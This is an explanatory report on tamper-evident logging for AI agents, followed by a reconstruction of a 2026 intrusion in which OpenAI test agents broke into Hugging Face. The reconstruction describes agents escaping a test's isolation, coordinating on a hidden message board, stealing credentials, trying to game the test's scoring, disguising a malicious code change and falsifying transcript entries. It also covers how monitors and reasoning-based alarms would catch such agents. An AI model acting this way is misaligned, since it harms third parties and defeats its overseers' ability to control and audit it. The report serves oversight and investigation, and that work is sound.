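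But the company can recalculate hashes too. It can put 0b64 into entry 3, work out that entry's new hash, 9ae2, and hand the auditor a chain with no mismatch. It can also change or delete the last entry without causing a mismatch, because no later entry refers to it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions without recalculating the later hashes. Checking the chain alone exposed nine of the edits but missed the one at the end. When they built a complete alternative history, the same check exposed nothing.

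The remedy is to give an outsider the latest hash before anyone has a reason to change the log. An auditor who already holds 51d9 will reject a chain that ends in 9ae2. A checkpoint combines the latest hash with the number of entries and the log owner's signature. The signature stops the company from claiming that the auditor made up the checkpoint. The company could send the checkpoint to an auditor or a timestamping service, or publish it in a public log or on a public blockchain. A second log run by the company would add little because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, readers would still have to trust the company.

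Checkpoints protect only the entries that came before them. If an agent acts once a second and its software publishes a checkpoint every 100 actions, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log. The company could also delay a checkpoint on purpose, so someone outside the company has to notice when one is late.

### Short proofs from a long log

To check one entry against a checkpoint in a plain chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later hash. This is slow, and may expose data that the auditor has no need to see. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one hash, the root, remains. The checkpoint contains the root. Here is the tree for a log of eight entries:

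```
                   root
              /            \
          h1-4              h5-8
         /    \            /    \
      h1-2    h3-4      h5-6    h7-8
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4    h5  h6  h7  h8
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The auditor then works up the tree:

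1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
3. Hash h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. Hash h1-4 with h5-8, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't have to see any other entry.

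A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the whole of an earlier one. Suppose the auditor holds a checkpoint from when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The company supplies h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The auditor hashes h1-4 with h5-6, which should give the old root. The auditor then hashes h5-6 with h7-8 to get h5-8, and hashes h1-4 with h5-8, which should give the new root. If the company had changed entry 2 since the checkpoint, no value of h1-4 would produce both roots. Under the formula in the standard from Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of one million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

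### Two versions of the same log

Both proofs compare a log with a checkpoint, but a dishonest operator could keep two logs with different checkpoints. The company in the invoice example might show its bank the log with the £4,000 payment and its auditor a log with a £400 payment. Each log would pass every check, and the bank and the auditor would discover the fraud only if they compared checkpoints. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

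Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness is an organisation, independent of the operator, that keeps a record of the last checkpoint it signed for a log. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying a consistency proof. After a witness signs a checkpoint that covers the £4,000 payment, the operator can't get the witness to sign one that covers the £400 version, because no consistency proof connects the two checkpoints.

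The operator could still show different versions of the log to different witnesses. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops such logs, a witness's signature means only that the witness has not seen a conflicting version. Readers should therefore require signatures from several witnesses, a number that the specification *tlog cosignature* calls a quorum. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With a quorum of two, the operator could collect enough signatures for each version from different witnesses.

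The reader's software also has to count logs correctly. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw that let one compromised log count several times towards a rule requiring several logs.

Certificate Transparency also shows that a trustworthy public log takes a lot of work. A single bit changed by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray has been enough to disqualify a log, and in April 2025 only six organisations ran logs, according to Cloudflare. That summer, a software fault left data missing from some of Cloudflare's new logs. In *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025), a Cloudflare engineer thanked another member of a public mailing list and explained that the company's own monitor had detected the problem but raised no alert. Logs of agents would also need outsiders who watch them closely.

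Logs of AI agents' actions might also have to last longer than certificate logs. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. Closing an old certificate log does limited harm because certificates expire, but a dispute over a payment made by an agent could begin years after the payment.

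### The missing email

Certificate Transparency logs are nearly complete because browsers reject unlogged certificates. An agent's payment or email normally goes through whether or not anyone logs it, so the same mathematics gives a much weaker guarantee that the log is complete.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and contains three such emails. The firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email passes through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log didn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

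Without the gateway's record, nobody could have known about the fourth email. Zhao and colleagues prove the general point by comparing two possible months. In one, the agent sends three approved emails. In the other, it also sends an unapproved fourth and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both months, so a check that reads only the log must give the same result for both. It can't confirm the firm's claim, because the claim is false in one of the months. Disproving the claim is easier, because a single email with no matching approval is enough, provided the record of approvals is complete.

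Cryptography does help detect deleted entries. If the agent had logged the fourth email and the firm had deleted the entry after a checkpoint, the consistency proof would fail. Sequence numbers, like those in Guda and colleagues' design for the lender, also expose gaps. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders that number their entries at five points an agent has to pass through to act, including model calls, tool calls and messages to other agents. But an action that bypasses the recorder gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

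Agents can bypass a log by using tools it doesn't cover. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that authorises and logs tool calls on a separate machine. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log would have lacked that action even if a proof showed the log was unaltered.

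### False entries with valid hashes

A Certificate Transparency log stores a copy of each certificate, but an agent's log usually stores descriptions of events that happened elsewhere. A description can be false when it is written, and a hash then shows only that it hasn't been changed since. Investigators of a real intrusion in 2026 had to deal with false records.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent program, and altered the program so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Even without interference, SWE-agent, another widely used agent program, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, because it rejected some of the model's replies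 and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, recognised 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the originals. The best AI reader recognised about half of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals.

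A separate ledger, written by a process outside the agent program, gave much better results. It recorded the traffic between the program and the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the agent's record, looking for omissions and additions. On new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests were small, with tasks of at most seven minutes and a single operator.

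The ledger had to record both model traffic and processes. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the agent's record. The ledger of model traffic therefore showed the false pass too. The ledger of processes exposed the change every time, because it held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

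### Receipts from the other party

The operator in that experiment controlled both the agent and the ledger, so a dishonest operator could have falsified both. But the company that supplied the model had its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. A record kept by the other party to an action is harder for the operator to change.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello to make such records routine. When an agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log with witnesses. If Railway had used such a system, PocketOS could have obtained a signed receipt for the deletion without relying on Cursor's log. The receipt would contain hashes of the request and the response, so PocketOS would need the originals to read the details.

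A service that conspires with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt, and an agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts. The public log might also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass verification. The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero, since services have little reason to issue receipts.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can keep keys from the computer's owner and issue a signed statement of which program it is running. *HANSARD* would keep its recorders' signing keys in one. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool gateway in one, so that an outsider could verify that the company had not modified the recording software. Stolen hardware keys could still defeat this check, and it would not cover actions that bypassed the gateway. transparency.dev's *Hardening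 Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) applies similar hardware to the witnesses themselves.

### Overhead and trust

Several groups have measured what these protections cost for agents.

| System | Measured overhead | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder: hash chain, Merkle trees and checkpoints on a public blockchain | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for a plain log; 512 bytes, against 272 | That every action reached the recorder, and that the blockchain remains available |
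| aiAuthZ: gateway on a separate machine with a hash-chained log | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision | The gateway and its keys, and that the agent has no other route |
| Sello: signed receipts from the services | 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes per call | At least one honest service, and a log that returns every receipt |
| Ledger of Dai and colleagues | Storage of 2.78 times the size of the agents' records | The ledger's operator, unless the model company has a copy |

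The times are medians except for aiAuthZ, and the Sello figure excludes sending the receipt over a network. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its software recorded about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds. That is 93 times as long as adding an entry to a list in memory, but a single step by an agent typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so computing time is a weak objection to tamper-evident logs.

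Outside checkpoints can cost more, depending on where they are published. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. If they have, a timestamping service or a witnessed log may be simpler and cheaper, though the paper doesn't test those alternatives.

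### Erasing an entry and keeping its hash

A permanent log conflicts with privacy if its entries contain people's names, messages or medical details. Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, and nobody can delete entries from a public blockchain. The usual solution is to encrypt the sensitive text and store it outside the chain, so that the chain contains only its hash and a few basic facts, such as the time and the tool. aiAuthZ erases a person's data by clearing the encrypted text and leaving the rest of the row in place. The chain still passes verification because its hashes haven't changed.

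The same arrangement lets an auditor read some entries and not others. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, so a company can release three events out of a thousand. The software derives those keys from a key for the whole batch, so deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the deleted key. To erase an event, the company has to destroy or replace the batch key, after saving any other events it still needs.

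A hash can also reveal a short, predictable entry. If the erased text was either "test positive" or "test negative", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. To prevent this, the logging system can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and erase the number when it erases the text. The time and the tool are still visible, and may be enough to identify someone. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies European data protection law. A court may also forbid erasure altogether.

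After an erasure, the log shows that an event took place but not what it was. An investigator could still recover the evidence from a copy that someone else kept. If the supplier in the invoice example had kept the original entry and its random number, the auditor could hash them, compare the result with the hash in the log, and confirm that the agent had recorded a payment of £4,000.

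## Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than a week passed before either company knew that the agents were OpenAI's. Three groups have since reconstructed the events, each from different records. Hugging Face relied heavily on logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, and OpenAI used records from its own systems. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, read transcripts and messages that OpenAI gave them.

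The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities.

### Three alerts and a disclosure

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI reports suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff link it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. |
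| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to an internal server that agents have taken over. OpenAI takes the server offline and then rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests. |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests reach the internet. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion but can't name the model behind it. |
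| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI reports unusual requests involving access rights on the internal server. Staff start to shut down ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved. |

In addition to the scanning, the staff who handled the June alert found that the agents were leaving one another messages on the internal server. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Another team had seen similar activity around 26 May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board when the second alert came. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have led it to act sooner.

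By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, which set off the third alert six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI's report lists no alert for the intrusion itself.

### Matching two investigations

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous system of agents, apparently built on a tool for security research. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose restrictions had been bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. The agents acted under other people's accounts and through a machine that belonged to neither company, so tracing the names in Hugging Face's logs led first to bystanders. An agent identifier would have helped only if the agents had left it on their requests.

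Hugging Face had one clue that pointed to OpenAI, the name of OpenAI's internal server in its evidence. But the name alone didn't prove that OpenAI was the source, since a company's server can also appear in the records of an attack if the company is another victim or the attacker plans to target it next. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face noticed the name.

OpenAI, by contrast, could in principle have identified the source by itself, because its transcripts contained the agents' commands and their reasoning about Hugging Face. But its staff had no reason to connect an alert about an internal server with a break-in at another company, and nobody had searched the transcripts for signs of one. OpenAI later found about 285 transcripts for the outside researchers by searching for indicators such as Hugging Face's web address. A similar search on 17 July might have revealed the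 connection three days earlier, although it would also have returned many unrelated runs, since developers routinely download models and datasets from Hugging Face.

A routine request revealed the link between the two incidents on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by OpenAI, this reply made OpenAI realise that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face then reported that it had also seen the name of OpenAI's server and the same third-party account.

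Each match alone could have been a coincidence. Two unrelated attackers can steal the same credential, for example, especially if its owner has left it exposed online. Matches in the credentials, the server name and the storage account are much less likely to all be coincidences, particularly since the two companies collected their evidence separately.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's first account "the victim's view" and says that OpenAI supplied the part Hugging Face couldn't. OpenAI's announcement came five days after that account. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, remarks that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The five-day wait for OpenAI's evidence could have mattered more if suspicion had fallen on the wrong country.

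### Counting the agents' actions

Schneier's post quotes the summary of a technical timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (UTC), and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. While its staff were stopping the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. They matched the log entries to commands, then matched the commands to Hugging Face's own logs.

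This pairing of records, one log from the agent's side and one from the service it acted on, would have helped at PocketOS. Here, however, the agents had full control of the outside machine and could have altered the logs there. Hugging Face can check those logs against its own, but only for actions that reached its systems. The total is also a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

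noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily figures: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 on 11 July. At least 28 per cent of the actions therefore came before the agents had got anything out of those systems. The figure of 17,600 measures the whole campaign, including preparations elsewhere, and overstates the activity inside Hugging Face.

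The reconstruction also clarified the extent of the damage. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with security tests. OpenAI, working from its own records, reported in August that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

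Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if investigators see no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, data may still have left by a route that those logs didn't cover. OpenAI's transcripts reduce this uncertainty because they record the other end of the same activity, but they too have gaps.

### The terms of outside access

*Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' traces and for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI soon gave some outsiders access to the transcripts on its own premises and under an agreement. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

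| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Period under study | 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, covering the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, collaboration, concealment and the influence of the test |
| Excluded | The safeguards, the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies |
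| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts including the agents' reasoning |
| Publication | The researchers could describe the scope and terms, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |

The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask its staff for data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as open and helpful.

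The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

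Wijk and colleagues knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating over removals, but they stand by their conclusions. An official with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited again. The EU's AI Office has such a right over the companies it supervises.

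The limits on scope probably mattered more than the limits on quotation. The researchers could establish what the agents did and wrote during the intrusion, but they were not free to assess why OpenAI let the tests continue after the June alert. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check it. The report's account of the company's response is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the report's key findings.

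### Who took part, and why

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests. About 1,200 of them communicated through the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

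The agents had chosen their own names, which made them harder to follow. Until their third visit, the researchers thought one agent's name referred to a phase of a project. Issuing each agent an identifier would have prevented that confusion.

The reconstructions differ on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' reasoning and messages that most were more interested in how the test was scored. Many believed their tasks were impossible, so a correct solution would not have helped them. They hoped material at Hugging Face would show them how to get a passing score anyway.

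An action log can't settle this question, because an agent would run much the same commands to download a dataset in either case. Written reasoning can mislead too, as the experiment by Turpin and others showed. But the researchers had reasoning from hundreds of separate agents, and messages the agents had written to one another for practical purposes. OpenAI's figures also fit the researchers' explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

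OpenAI could look further back than either of the other groups because it had kept records from training. Its staff searched the reasoning from earlier runs and found that agents had probed the systems around them increasingly often during one training run that contributed to the research model. No customer, victim or cloud host could have supplied this evidence about a model's development, and the outside researchers had no mandate to examine it.

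### Gaps in the transcripts

On their first visits, Wijk and colleagues worked from the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI provided a second, partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for the message board's address. The researchers substantially expanded and revised their report based on the larger set.

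To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript step that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts lacked some steps, they could read only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

That is good coverage for a six-day inquiry, but with a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The sample also came from the message board, so it excludes agents that never wrote there. Agents shared some information through other services as well. The researchers' searches suggested that this was a small part of the total, but they could search only the transcripts they had.

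The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator's rights over the system that held the board. The researchers saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that deletions affected the reconstruction much, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, when the agents' control was greatest.

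The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. Each had only an approximate start and end time, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. The estimates are good enough to show that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first when their actions were close together. A trace in OpenTelemetry's format would have included a start and end time for every step.

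Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these entries, because it detects later changes and they were false when written.

Even with this much evidence, Wijk and colleagues say they don't know what stopped much of the attack. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators the researchers had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The transcripts show only that the runs ended.

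### AI models as readers

Nobody could have read all this material unaided. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading 1,300 of them at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. OpenAI had an even larger task. Chaos Labs' *Black Hat USA 2026 · Incident analysis*, a page about the company's conference talk, puts the number of logs OpenAI reviewed at 7 billion.

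A language model that sorted Hugging Face's security alerts helped to detect the intrusion, and AI agents then read the log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before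 they need it.

Wijk and colleagues met the same obstacle at OpenAI, whose safeguards at first interfered with their analysis. OpenAI turned the safeguards off for them and raised the amount of text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. These decisions, which made the inquiry possible at that speed, were up to the company under investigation.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, organised into teams of agents that produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could by hand but had to trust the model for much of the rest. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

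Other errors were harder to spot because they were matters of judgement. In one transcript, an agent had used a stolen credential to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a description that made it look harmless. The AI agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, asked by the researchers to review the episode, suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Their report may therefore be too generous to the agents, or make them seem better organised than they were.

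Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts also created a conflict of interest, because the model had taken part in the intrusion. The researchers found no case in which it lied to them, but they say they might not have detected one. Having another company's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check, but not a replacement for human readers, who the researchers believe would have avoided most of the errors given enough time.

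The counts of messages and agents are more reliable than the descriptions of motives, because software can count entries without interpreting them. Classifying the messages takes judgement, so the estimate that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face is less certain than the number that used the message board. Staff at the two companies had already matched the credentials, the server name and the storage account, so the central finding doesn't depend on AI readers.

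### Earlier activity that outsiders found

In September 2026, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters that OpenAI agents had taken over two users' accounts at Hugging Face. He said the agents had also sent files in an odd format to its servers as early as 13 May, two months before the July intrusion. He and other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that they had succeeded. Claims Journal carried the Reuters story as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

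OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May. Its August report says that on that day an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file, and that on 26 May agents used exposed credentials to create content on Hugging Face. The researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond what the report described. OpenAI said it had privately notified Hugging Face of the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

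The evidence for this attribution, as Reuters describes it, is weaker than the evidence for July. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity closely matched the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed with the attribution. A match in behaviour is less conclusive than finding the same stolen credentials in two companies' records. OpenAI's account of 13 May supports part of the claim, and its transcripts could probably show whether the rest is true.

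Wiedermann-Moeller argues that if OpenAI had caught the behaviour in May, it could have prevented the July intrusion. This is possible, but neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the May activity was part of the later attack, so stopping it would not have removed a step from that attack. Catching it would have given OpenAI a warning, but OpenAI let the test continue after another warning on 27 June.

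The September findings undermine confidence that the reconstructions are complete. OpenAI had reviewed millions of past runs, yet outsiders were still finding activity that its report had not fully described. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned that its agents were behind an incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after the Nightingale Collective discovered it. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues could not have filled this gap, because the period OpenAI set for it began on 26 June.

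### New alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI's main change is to monitor the reasoning of many more of its agents. It already used AI to check the reasoning of agents that wrote code for its own staff, but had paid less attention to training runs and tests. It now plans to cover every use of a model with access to tools. The monitors will look for signs of behavior such as cheating, deception, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards.

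An alarm is meant to reach staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the most serious alarms will page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers, and a tool to halt all tests of one kind at once. Other planned changes include more sensors on its machines and clearer rules about who can order a shutdown.

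OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This timing is plausible because, by OpenAI's chronology, the agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. The monitoring could have taken roughly two days to detect them and still have given more than a day's warning.

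But OpenAI's report gives no test results for the claim and doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. OpenAI also improved its searches after it knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and that knowledge makes an old incident easier to detect than a new one. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the company's remedies, so their report doesn't independently check the claim.

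The rule about pausing may prove more important than the monitor. On 27 June the alarm worked and staff correctly identified the test and the message board, but they decided that the test could continue. Under the new rule they would have been expected to stop it, because they knew the activity was real. If false alarms are frequent, though, staff will be under pressure to dismiss alarms quickly so that research can continue.

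The monitors also depend on agents continuing to write openly about what they are doing. The agents did so in July, and OpenAI describes their reasoning about deceiving the test's scoring system as highly explicit. If an agent wrote less about its plans, the monitors would have only its actions to evaluate.

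## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

An incident report is a notice to an authority that a specified harm or near-harm has occurred. California has required AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, but the law covers few incidents less serious than injury or disaster. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion voluntarily, and a state official told lawmakers in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

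### Rules in California, New York and the European Union

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of compute. Those with revenue above $500 million a year count as "large" and have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two categories and almost the same list of incidents, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives 1 January 2027 as the act's starting date.

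The EU's AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for AI systems and models. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and requires their providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it, but Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign.

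| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What counts | Three kinds of event involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and one involving deception by a model | Almost the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
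| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, also the police or a safety agency | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
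| What stays confidential | The report, which is exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Trade secrets and security details in the yearly summary, which starts in 2028 and is anonymised | Trade secrets and other protected information | Trade secrets and other protected information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each member state | For breaching the Act itself, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
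| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Not in practice, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Under both state laws, smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large ones.

The reports also differ greatly in detail. A report in California needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. Under the EU code, a company should report the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. Article 73 also prohibits a provider from altering the system before informing the authorities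 if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes, while SB 53 has no such rule.

### Was the July intrusion a "critical safety incident"?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
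3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

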